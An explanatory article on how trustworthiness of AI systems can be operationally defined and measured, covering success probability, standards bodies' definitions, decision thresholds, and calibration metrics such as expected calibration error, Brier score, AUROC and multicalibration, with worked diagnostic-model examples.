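# Operational definitions of trustworthiness for AI systems: success probability, reliability, calibration and appropriate reliance

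## Trust, trustworthiness and operational definitions

A trustworthy AI system is one that people are right to trust. Engineers, regulators, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what makes a system trustworthy. An operational definition is meant to settle the question in practice by specifying something measurable. The simplest is the probability that the system produces the output its users want in a given case. Other definitions are based on how closely a system's stated confidence matches its record, how consistently it behaves, whether people follow its advice when they should, or which obligations the system and its makers meet.

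A model that checks chest scans for a certain disease might be right in 95 of 100 test cases. How good that score is depends first on which cases the testers used. If five of the 100 patients were ill, a program that always answers "healthy" would also score 95, yet it would miss every sick patient. Another model with the same score might find all five and send five healthy people for a needless second scan. It also matters who decided which answers were right, whether the score holds in a hospital with older scanners, whether the model gives any warning in the five cases it gets wrong, and whether the doctors notice.

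*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, similarly recommends that accuracy figures come with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use, and with details of the test method. Accuracy measures should account for false positives and false negatives, and should hold beyond the training conditions.

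### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. A radiologist who expects an AI model to be right, and accepts being exposed to its mistakes, trusts it. A colleague who signs off the model's reports because she has no time to check them relies on it, whatever she thinks of it. In both cases, the model may or may not be trustworthy. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with AI ethics principles, and found that the papers often treat trust and trustworthiness as the same thing. The review also points out that people use technology from makers they distrust, sometimes because their job requires it.

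The confusion does most damage when researchers try to measure trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise studies that equate programmers' trust in an assistant with the share of its suggestions they accept. Some of those studies have co-authors at companies with a commercial interest in wider adoption. An acceptance rate measures reliance, which can occur without trust. A programmer under time pressure may accept code that she doubts, and many programmers use these assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether an assistant deserves it.

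Most later work borrows its account of trust from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 defined it as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to the trusting party, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other. This willingness depends partly on three perceived qualities of the other party: ability (competence in the domain at hand), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles which that person accepts). As Baltes and colleagues explain the model, people also differ in their general propensity to trust, and whether they act on their trust depends on how much risk they see. The outcome then changes how they judge the other party next time. Two radiologists with the same diagnostic model and the same test results may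 therefore trust the model to different degrees without either being mistaken about it.

Ability is easy to define for software, for example as how often a model gets the diagnosis right. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, because a diagnostic model has no goodwill. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) describes a version by Lee and See that adapts these qualities to automation, in which the user judges a system's performance, intent and predictability. Duenser and Douglas instead describe a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier, so benevolence and integrity apply to the company.

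Some philosophers argue that a machine can be reliable but never trustworthy. Most of them define trust as reliance plus some extra factor, and many tie that factor to the possibility of betrayal, which they think machines are incapable of. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the phrase "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. Other writers adapt theories of trust to machines, for instance by treating trust as a kind of contract. People who reserve the word "trust" for other people still need some measurement to judge when relying on a machine is wise. It remains unsettled whether the definition should cover only the machine's ability or also the supplier's conduct.

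### What an operational definition is for

An operational definition includes the procedure for measuring the property it defines. For example, fever can be defined operationally as a reading of 38 °C or more on an ear thermometer, whereas "an unhealthy rise in body temperature" does not specify a measurement. The operational definition loses some of the meaning, because thermometers break and a patient can be gravely ill at 37 °C. But two nurses who use it will usually agree, and a third can check their results.

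Liebherr and colleagues give a partly operational definition of trustworthiness for AI. They call a system trustworthy in a scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario, and trustworthy without qualification when it does so in every scenario it is designed for. The verdict is yes or no and depends on how the user writes the requirement. The diagnostic model fails if the requirement is a correct answer for every patient, but passes, at least on the test cases, if the requirement is 90 correct answers in 100. They want a definition that can support quantitative measurement, so the requirement for a system that sometimes errs has to include a number.

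Such definitions have three main uses, which require different amounts of precision. Comparison requires the least. A hospital choosing between two models needs the same quantity measured in the same way for both. Certification also requires a threshold and a measurement that an outsider can repeat, and it may have legal consequences. In the European Union, products that conform to a technical standard cited in the Official Journal are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The third use is deciding whether to deploy a system, where the measured quantity is only one input. NIST wants that decision to rest on an assessment in context and on the relative risks, costs and benefits. A hospital might accept a success rate of 95 in 100 from a model that decides which scans a doctor reads first, but not let the same model send patients home.

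### The standards and their lists

Standards bodies use a definition of trustworthiness from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). Their technical report TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Stakeholders include anyone whom a decision affects and anyone who believes that it affects them, so the patient is a stakeholder as well as the hospital that bought the model. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), which covers information technology in general, keeps the definition and adds that verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence.

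That is only part of an operational definition, because it requires measurement but doesn't specify what to measure or how much of it is enough. The 2020 report explicitly excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness from its scope.

The two documents define reliability differently. The 2020 report defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The 2022 vocabulary, as NIST quotes it, defines it as the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure", over a given interval of time and under given conditions. The newer definition is much closer to a test plan because it includes a period and conditions, which the older one omits. A tester could state what a diagnostic model is required to do, run it for a year in one hospital, and count the failures.

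Standards and policy documents spell out trustworthiness by listing qualities. The European Commission's expert group set out seven requirements in 2019, including human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. NIST's framework has seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary gives fifteen examples, adding accuracy, controllability and robustness to the twelve in the 2020 report. European standards writers are also addressing the qualities one at a time. The first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2026 draft, covers logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. The third part, published for comment in August as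 DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers human oversight.

One can measure many of these qualities individually, but the lists do not show how to measure trustworthiness as a whole. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, and warns that addressing the characteristics individually will not ensure trustworthiness, because improving one often worsens another. It adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, this means that a system's overall score is its lowest individual score. But finding the lowest requires a common scale, and the framework gives no way to convert between scores for privacy and accuracy. Duenser and Douglas ask whether a system must satisfy every principle before people can trust it, or only some, and which. Some scores may also be missing, since NIST's companion guidance, *Measure*,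 instructs organisations to document the characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. The lists also change. NIST is now revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), after the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

### How researchers define and measure it

Researchers have not agreed on a definition either. The evidence comes from *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang et al., 2026), a scoping review (a survey that maps what a literature contains) of papers from AIES and FAccT, two conferences on AI and society. The reviewers collected the 241 items from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness" in the body of the text (the 2025 AIES papers had not yet appeared). They then excluded literature reviews, papers that touch on trustworthiness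 only in passing, and papers that discuss the need for it without defining, measuring or modelling it, which left 43 papers.

The definitions in those 43 papers fall under seven themes. Eleven papers treat transparency as the foundation of trustworthiness, nine stress ethical considerations such as fairness, and nine borrow an existing model or definition, such as that of Mayer and his co-authors. Only three define trustworthiness in terms of justified reliance on a system's reliability and technical robustness, the theme nearest to success probability. Similarly, among the qualities on the ISO/IEC list, transparency appears in 21 papers and reliability in three. Sorting papers this way takes judgment, and the three coders' agreement on a first sample was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They raised it to 0.91 through discussion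 and recoding.

The measurements are more troubling than the definitions. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the field conflates measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Seven papers measure reliance, mostly by how often participants' answers agree with the system's. Three use rating scales that capture what users feel or perceive. Nine use properties of the system or its output, such as precision (the share of the model's positive findings that are correct), and eleven use interviews, surveys or other qualitative methods. Mehrotra and colleagues also looked for verification, which is confirmation by objective evidence that a system has the qualities specified, and validation, which is the same confirmation under real conditions of use. Of the 43 papers, 34 had no explicit approach to either. The most common method among the other nine was a survey, used in five papers, which can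 show what people think of a system but not whether they are right.

The two conferences have a strong interest in ethics and do not represent all AI research, and papers on medical devices might well look different. Still, the figure of 34 is more striking because the reviewers had already excluded papers that did no defining, measuring or modelling. Mehrotra and colleagues also argue for measurements that outsiders can check, because a supplier loses sales by telling customers that they have too much confidence in its product. They are sceptical of a single overall score because they see no one correct way to put the separate qualities on a common scale, and no ground truth for the total.

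Better measurement may not end the disagreement. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which draws on a discussion among heads of institutes at George Washington University, attributes the lack of a definition to different worldviews rather than a technical gap. Technocrats treat trust as a problem of metrology, the science of measurement, while others see a social contract, a question of power, or a matter of everyday checking. Defining trustworthiness as success probability takes the technocrats' view. This definition is attractive because, unlike the lists, it uses a single quantity, so there is nothing to combine. But the word "desired" then has to cover every quality somebody cares about. For example, if an answer that leaks a patient's records is to count as a failure, the standard for success must rule out such leaks.

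### Notation

Write *x* for the input, here one patient's scan, and *c* for the context, meaning the circumstances of use apart from the input that affect the output or whether it counts as a success. For the diagnostic model, *c* might include the instructions the hospital has set for the software and the purpose for which the doctor wants the answer. The success probability is then

p(*x*, *c*) = the probability that the system's output is a desired output, given input *x* and context *c*.

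European law also defines performance relative to a context. According to the definitions reproduced in CEN's draft, the AI Act treats performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider has stated.

The diagnostic model's test score estimates the average of p(*x*, *c*) over the cases in the test, not its value for any particular patient. Suppose that 80 of the hundred scans are clear and the model has a success probability of 1 on each of them, while the other 20 are blurred and it has a success probability of 0.75 on each. The expected number of correct answers is 80 + 15 = 95. If a patient with a blurred scan is told that the model is right 95 times in 100, that is true of the test, but the patient's risk of error is 25%, five times the test average of 5%.

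## Trustworthiness as the probability of a desired output

The score for a whole system is a weighted average of p(*x*, *c*) over the cases it meets. Write w(*x*, *c*) for the share of those cases that have input *x* and context *c*, with all the shares adding up to 1. Then

S = Σ w(*x*, *c*) · p(*x*, *c*), summed over every combination of input and context.

A system with fixed success probabilities can score differently in different places, because the weights depend on where people use it. The diagnostic model that gets every clear scan right and 75% of the blurred ones scores 0.95 in a hospital where one scan in five is blurred. In a hospital with older scanners, where three in five are blurred, the same model scores S = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. If a supplier advertises a score of 95%, that figure describes the model's performance on the first hospital's mix of scans, and the second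 hospital has to recalculate the average with its own weights.

### Who defines it this way

Few authors state this definition outright, and the clearest statement comes from political science. Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, defines trustworthiness as the objective probability that a trustee behaves as the truster prefers, and trust as the truster's own estimate of that probability. Both range from 0 to 1, and the truster's estimate can be too high or too low. Bauer mostly has people and governments in mind, but he deliberately allows the trustee to be an object, such as a die, a car or a plane.

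He also notes that the literature he reviewed never directly states the idea of trustworthiness as a probability. He finds it implicit in accounts such as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's, which describes trustworthiness in terms of ability, benevolence and integrity. He reads these qualities as raising the probability of good behaviour. On this reading, they are causes of trustworthiness rather than parts of it. Benevolence then matters only because it makes success more likely, so there is no need to look for it in software.

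Bauer leaves context out of the concept because he thinks including it would complicate a simple statement. He counts it among the causes instead. *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) contains an example that shows the drawback. A military analyst needs a reading just after a sandstorm, from a sensor that usually fails in those conditions. If 90 of the sensor's 100 past readings were right, but only two of the ten taken after sandstorms were, its overall success rate is 90%, but the rate that matters to the analyst is 20%.

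Cerutti and colleagues handle this in two steps. They compute a degree of trustworthiness from the past record, then discount it by the analyst's confidence that the record applies today. The discount can lower the result but never raise it. Putting *c* in the definition makes the second step unnecessary and also lets good conditions raise the result. For example, in calm weather the same sensor was right 88 times in 90, or about 98%. Bauer could get the same figures by describing the behaviour more narrowly, as "gives a correct reading after a sandstorm", so the two approaches differ partly in where they state the conditions. But someone who forgets to narrow the description will use the 90%.

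Computer scientists who study groups of interacting programs use the same measure, usually calling it trust. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) rates a program from 0 (absolutely untrustworthy) to 1 (absolutely trustworthy) by the probability that it will perform an expected action in a transaction. The model first treats every rating as equally likely, then updates after each success or failure. Eight successes and two failures give an expected rating of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75, slightly below the observed success rate of 0.8, because ten transactions are not much evidence.

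In machine learning, *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (2021) applies the idea to single predictions. It counts an image classifier's prediction as trustworthy if it turns out to be correct, and trains a second model to estimate, from the image alone, the probability that the classifier is right. This comes close to estimating p for one input, whereas most test reports give only S. The scores in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (2020) measure something different because they also depend on how confident a neural network is when it is right or wrong.

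### Trust as an estimate of the same probability

Other writers put the probability in the mind of the person who trusts. The sociologist Diego Gambetta wrote in 1988 that trust is "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent assesses what another will do. When people call someone trustworthy, he wrote, they mean that the probability of helpful or at least harmless behaviour is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation". Gambetta's "trustworthy" is therefore a yes-or-no verdict that the probability meets a threshold, rather than the probability itself, and the threshold depends on the cooperation in question.

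Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that reducing trust to a probability hides the reasons for the estimate. The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that the concept of trust adds nothing to an analysis of commercial risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were only a probability, but they argue that it is more than that. A father who wonders whether a young man will see his daughter home safely asks about the man's character and upbringing rather than asking for a percentage. The reasons also affect what anyone can do about a low estimate. For example, training can address doubts about a colleague's competence but not doubts about her willingness.

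The same holds for software. A success probability of 0.75 on blurred scans might be due to the images, in which case a second scan would help, or to a gap in the training data, in which case it would not. This is a good objection to treating a probability as a full account of trust, but a weaker one to the definition of trustworthiness, because a hospital that knows the probability can also investigate the causes.

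Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, try to account for the reasons for trust while also measuring it numerically. They follow recent definitions in which trusting a machine always means trusting it to uphold a particular contract. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) restates one of these definitions, by Jacovi and co-authors, in which the contract can be any legal or social agreement about how the machine should behave in a given task. It also suggests that a probability may represent trust better than a yes or no. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) similarly treats trust as an estimate of whether a promise will be kept.

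In the framework of Zahedi and colleagues, a user has several hypotheses, or mental models, about how the system works, and gives each a probability. The believed likelihood that the system meets the contract is then

P(contract met) = Σ P(contract met | M) · P(M), summed over the mental models M.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that a model was trained on scans like hers. If it was, she expects it to meet the contract 95% of the time. If it wasn't, she expects 60%. Her estimate of the probability that the model meets the contract is therefore 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845. The framework's measure of trust rises with this estimate. Her trust is appropriate when her estimate equals the actual probability, so if the actual probability is 0.95, she trusts the model too little. The actual probability is a success probability, with the contract as the standard for success.

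Zahedi and colleagues criticize earlier computational work for conflating trust with reliability. That work could not represent a user's unease about a system that gets the right result in a way the user cannot explain, or that pursues goals the user does not share. Their mental models include the system's goals and methods as well as its competence. They still reduce all of this to a single probability, which suggests that a one-number definition can capture more than its critics assume, provided that the contract covers what the user cares about.

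Engineers of safety-critical equipment usually count failures per unit of time. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), a software architect who works on driver-assistance systems gives his target as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. At that rate, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have about three failures a year in total. Converting the rate into a success probability per case requires the number of cases per hour. If the software makes ten decisions a second, and any wrong decision is a failure, the target allows one wrong decision in about 3.6 trillion.

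Many writers on AI governance regard correct operation of this kind as only part of trustworthiness. *Update Opacity* (2026) calls it an engineering core that trustworthiness expands into a broader social and normative profile. Someone who defines trustworthiness as success probability can count an unfair output as a failure, just like a leak. Accountability is harder to include because it concerns what the supplier does after a failure, rather than a feature of any output.

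### Testing a system against an expectation

D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, built a logic called TPTND, in which "this process is trustworthy" can be the conclusion of a formal proof. The proof starts from an expected probability *a* for a certain output. A tester runs the process *n* times and records the frequency *f* of that output. The tester also chooses a threshold ε(*n*), which depends on the number of runs and on the application. The process is trustworthy for that output if

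|*a* − *f*| ≤ ε(*n*),

and untrustworthy if the gap is larger. The tester needs no access to the inside of the process, so the rule also works for closed commercial software.

D'Asaro and colleagues illustrate this definition with a die of unknown origin. A fair die shows a five with probability 1/6, but this one shows a five in five of its first ten throws. The 95% confidence interval around that frequency, roughly the range of probabilities that fit the result, runs from 0.19 to 0.81. It excludes 1/6, so the die counts as untrustworthy. Twenty more throws produce three fives, for a total of eight in 30. The interval is then 0.12 to 0.46, which includes 1/6, so the die now counts as trustworthy.

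Their more practical example is a program that shortlists CVs, which they test for gender bias by comparing the share of women on the shortlist with the share in the Italian population. To pass, the program needs at least two women on a shortlist of ten, or at least ten on a shortlist of 30. The test becomes stricter as the sample grows, so a tester who wants the program to pass has a reason to stop early.

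The rule differs from the plain definition in what it compares. Suppose that a hospital expects a diagnostic model to be right 60% of the time, tests it on 100 scans, and sets the threshold with the usual approximation for a 95% interval:

ε(100) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096.

A model that gets between 51 and 69 scans right passes, with a gap of zero at 60. A model that gets 70 right fails, and one that gets 95 right fails by a wide margin, because its score is too far above the expectation. Under the plain definition, 0.95 is better than 0.70, which is better than 0.60. With only ten scans, the threshold is about 0.30, and any score from three to nine passes.

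A two-sided test suits dice and shortlists, since too many fives are as suspicious as too few. For correct answers, a tester could drop the upper limit and require only that *f* be at least *a* − ε(*n*). The model with 95 correct answers would then pass, but so would the one with 60. Setting the expected probability at 1 does not help either, because with the exact interval that D'Asaro and colleagues use for the die, a single wrong answer would make any system untrustworthy.

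The tester must still choose what probability to expect. D'Asaro and colleagues describe a coin that lands heads once in ten tosses. It is untrustworthy if the tester expects heads half the time, and trustworthy if the tester assumes a biased coin that lands heads 30% of the time. In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero accept that trustworthiness always depends on who is judging and on which output, so a chatbot might be trustworthy about historical events but not about current ones. They also describe the expected behaviour as a normatively or ethically desirable benchmark, not merely a forecast. A hospital that sets the benchmark at the 95% it needs will reject the model that is right 60% of the time. The logic gives the sensible answer here, but only because the hospital has already decided how much success is enough.

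Petrolo and colleagues also consider a classifier that has passed its tests and then labels a husky as a wolf. A layperson accepts the label, but a dog trainer who knows the same test results does not. Petrolo and colleagues distinguish trust based on the tests alone, which both people have, from trust that also requires the output to fit what the person already believes. The case is simpler to describe using p(*x*, *c*), since the tests estimate an average over many pictures, while the trainer knows something about this picture. She can agree with the layperson about the average and still be right to reject the label.

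Later work has extended the logic. Kubyshkina and Primiero, in *Trustworthy AI*, reformulate it in terms of possible worlds, a standard tool of modal logic, and keep the comparison between expected probability and tested frequency. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024) formalises what follows from a trusting person's assumptions about a program. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, list further extensions, including measures that detect bias and a platform for testing classifiers.

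Ceragioli and Primiero ask when a copy of a trustworthy system is also trustworthy. The copy might be a bank's credit-scoring model with adjusted settings, or the same model retrained on data from a local branch. They define four grades of copy (justifiably, equally, weakly and almost trustworthy), which differ in how many of the original's outputs the copy preserves and how closely. Suppliers often revise models, so a test result for an old version is of little use without some account of when trustworthiness carries over to the new one.

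### From a probability to a decision

Defining trustworthiness simply as the probability of a desired output has advantages over related definitions. If two models face the same cases and the same standard for success, they can be ranked by score without anyone having to weigh transparency against accuracy. Anyone with suitable cases can test a model and count its successes, whatever the supplier discloses about it. The definition applies equally to a person, a thermometer and a language model, so it does not depend on whether machines can betray anyone. A probability, unlike a grade or a list of qualities, can be used directly in a decision.

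Suppose that relying on an output brings a gain G if the output is a success and a loss L if it is a failure, and that not relying on it brings neither. The expected value of relying is

*p*G − (1 − *p*)L.

This is positive when *p*(G + L) is greater than L, so the rule is to rely on the output when

*p* > L / (G + L).

If a correct answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the threshold is 0.9. If a wrong answer loses 99, the threshold is 0.99. If the gain and loss are equal, it is 0.5, which is also the cut-off that *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* describes for two common training methods. The rule gives an exact value for Gambetta's "high enough". The use of such a probability in formal models of when to place trust goes back at least to the sociologist James Coleman's 1990 model, which Bauer cites.

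The choice of probability in the rule makes a large difference. The table gives the total value of relying on the diagnostic model for 100 scans, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9.

| | Rely on all scans | Rely on clear scans only |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital (20 blurred, average 0.95) | +50 | +80 |
| Second hospital (60 blurred, average 0.85) | −50 | +40 |

In the first hospital the average exceeds 0.9, so a manager who knows only the average will use the model for every patient. This is better than not using the model at all, but using it on the blurred scans, where the success probability is 0.75, loses 30 points. In the second hospital the average is below 0.9, so a manager who knows only the average would reject the model altogether, although it never makes a mistake on the clear scans.

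The threshold also assumes that not using the model has a value of zero, but usually someone else would handle the case. If a doctor who reads the scan succeeds with probability *q*, with the same gain and loss, then G and L cancel out and the rule becomes *p* > *q*. If the scan has to be read and the only available doctor succeeds with probability 0.8, a model that succeeds with probability 0.85 would be worth using, though both fall below the 0.9 threshold. Using a single L assumes that every failure is equally harmful, which is seldom true in medicine.

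### What practitioners want

The definition is also close to what many practitioners say they mean by trustworthiness. In March and April 2026, Bosch, Kazman and their two co-authors interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, cars, aviation, banking, energy and government. All were adopting generative AI for software development or building systems that contain it. Bosch and colleagues report that the interviewees converged on one working definition, which a telecoms architect put as "nothing more, nothing less": a system is trustworthy if it does its intended job, behaves consistently, and does nothing beyond that job.

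The first part of that definition is success probability almost word for word. The last part fits if the standard for success is strict enough. An architect in defence surveillance gave the example of a system that does its job but also talks "to some secret server somewhere". A tester can count that as a failure if the test can detect it. Consistency fits less well, because an average does not show whether the system gives the same answer twice.

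The eighteen participants agreed less closely than the summary suggests. Some added privacy, regulatory compliance, an audit trail or human oversight. The researchers chose participants for variety, found some through their own professional networks, and do not present the sample as representative. Still, the interviews show that people who work on very different products tend to start with whether the product works, even without a common standard to prompt them.

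They disagreed about how to establish that it does. The defence architect was the most comfortable with probabilities. He said that success is "no longer digital, on or off", and that an agent that works fast enough can try 100 times until its result falls within an acceptable margin. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. But the attempts may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it every time. Something also has to recognise the successful attempt. The architect added that his customers struggle to define an acceptable margin.

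Others looked for trustworthiness outside the model. "I don't trust AI at all," said a practitioner who modernises company software and relies on human validation and quality gates. Success probability still applies to his case if the system under test includes those checks. Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time, and that a reviewer catches and corrects nine in ten of its errors without spoiling any correct answers. Together they are right 98% of the time. That figure gives little information about the model, and it will fall if the reviewer gets tired and misses more errors.

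The complaint that is hardest to reconcile with this definition came from a development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines. Bosch and colleagues call it the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. Most outputs are right, but nobody can tell which are wrong, and without a reliable way to check them the system is untrustworthy in practice. If each correct output brings a gain of 1 and each wrong output a loss of 9, using all ten is worth 8 − 18 = −10, so the planner should use none of them. If the planner could identify the two wrong outputs, using the other eight would be worth 8, although the system's average success probability would still be 0.8.

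## Calibration, and knowing when not to answer

The airline planner's problem would be smaller if each output came with an estimate of its success probability. On one view of trustworthiness, a system deserves trust if it indicates how likely each output is to be right.

This view can reverse a ranking by success probability. Suppose a hospital gains 1 for each correct answer it relies on and loses 9 for each wrong one. The diagnostic model that is right on 95 of 100 scans, but gives no warning about the other five, is worth 50 (95 − 45) if the hospital relies on all its answers. A model that is right on only 60, but marks exactly the 40 wrong answers as doubtful, is worth 60, because the hospital can ignore those 40.

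In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model cannot always be right, because some questions are uncertain and every model has limited information, and that accurate confidence is the realistic alternative. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) list ways a user can act on accurate confidence, such as passing a hard question to a stronger model or asking a person to review the answer.

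### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. To measure this, testers usually sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success across the bins:

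ECE = Σ wₖ · |rₖ − fₖ|, summed over the bins *k*,

where wₖ is the share of all answers that fall in bin *k*, rₖ is their mean stated confidence, and fₖ is the share of them that are right.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 0.82 confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half at 0.88 confidence and gets all of them right. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has a mean confidence of 0.85 and a success rate of 0.85, so the ECE is 0. With bins half as wide, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.12 between confidence and success rate, so the ECE is 0.12.

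The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome:

B = (1/*n*) Σ (rᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the system states *r*, the expected score is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *r* = *p*. Exaggerating or understating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

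Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts. If all the answers in a bin have the same stated confidence, then

B = Σ wₖ(rₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − S)² + S(1 − S).

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how much the success rates in the bins differ from the overall success rate S. It lowers the score because a system that separates easy cases from hard ones is more informative. The last term depends only on how often the system succeeds. Forecasters call the miscalibration term "reliability" and a graph of success rate against stated confidence a "reliability diagram", but neither term refers to reliability in the engineer's sense of performing without failure.

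Discrimination is the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank successes above failures no better than chance, and 1 means every success scores higher than every failure.

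Two hypothetical systems each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 80. System 1 always outputs a confidence of 0.80. System 2 outputs 0.99 on every success and 0.30 on every failure.

| | System 1 (always 0.80) | System 2 (0.99 or 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.068 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.018 |

System 1 is perfectly calibrated. System 2 states probabilities that are slightly too low for its successes and much too high for its failures, so its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068. Yet System 2 is far more useful. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the threshold is 0.9, so a user would use nothing from System 1 and only the 80 correct answers from System 2. Whatever the gain and loss, a user who applies the rule to the stated probabilities never does worse with System 2 than with System 1.

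The Brier score ranks the two correctly because it includes resolution, which is 0 for System 1 and 0.16 for System 2. Someone with a record of past cases can also easily correct System 2's miscalibration by relabelling 0.99 as 1 and 0.30 as 0. Relabelling can't help System 1 because it gives the same number every time.

Discrimination alone is not enough either, at least for a user who takes the stated probabilities at face value. A system that stated 0.99 on its successes and 0.95 on its failures would also have an AUROC of 1. But every probability would exceed the threshold of 0.9, so the user would rely on every answer, for a total value of 80 − 180 = −100.

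### Calibration within groups

A system can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every group of cases. The diagnostic model gets all 80 clear scans right and 75% of the 20 blurred ones, so if it states 95% confidence on every scan, its calibration error is 0. But its stated confidence is five points too low for clear scans and 20 points too high for blurred ones. Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. In the hospital where 60 scans in 100 are blurred, the model is right 85% of the time, so stating 95% confidence gives a calibration error of 0.10. If the groups are men and women, or patients of different ages, the error hidden by the average is also unfair.

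Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed multicalibration as a remedy in 2018. It requires confidence scores to match the success rate, within a set tolerance, at every confidence level within every group in a chosen collection. The collection may be very large, and the groups may overlap. An algorithm can achieve this by repeatedly finding a group and a confidence level where the gap exceeds the tolerance, then shifting those scores by the size of the gap. Correcting a gap *g* in a share *w* of the cases lowers the Brier score by *wg*². Since the Brier score cannot fall below zero, the corrections eventually stop.

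Two corrections are enough for the diagnostic model. Lowering its confidence on blurred scans from 0.95 to 0.75 reduces the Brier score by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008, and raising it on clear scans from 0.95 to 1 reduces the score by 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002. The corrected model is calibrated in both hospitals because its confidence levels no longer depend on the share of blurred scans.

Multicalibration protects only the groups that are specified, and each group needs enough cases to reveal a gap. If every combination of input and context were its own group, the stated confidence would have to equal p(*x*, *c*). A hospital cannot check that, because each patient's scan occurs only once. A calibration claim is therefore always about some set of cases, and narrowing the set makes the claim more useful but harder to test.

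### How well language models state their confidence

Much of the work on calibration in machine learning goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss and two co-authors. They found that the deep image classifiers of the time were overconfident, although older and smaller networks had been well calibrated. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. This changes the network's confidence without changing its answers.

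That remedy requires access to the raw scores, which suppliers of commercial language models often withhold. Training can also make those scores less well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's internal probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning. Many researchers now ask a model to state its confidence as a number instead.

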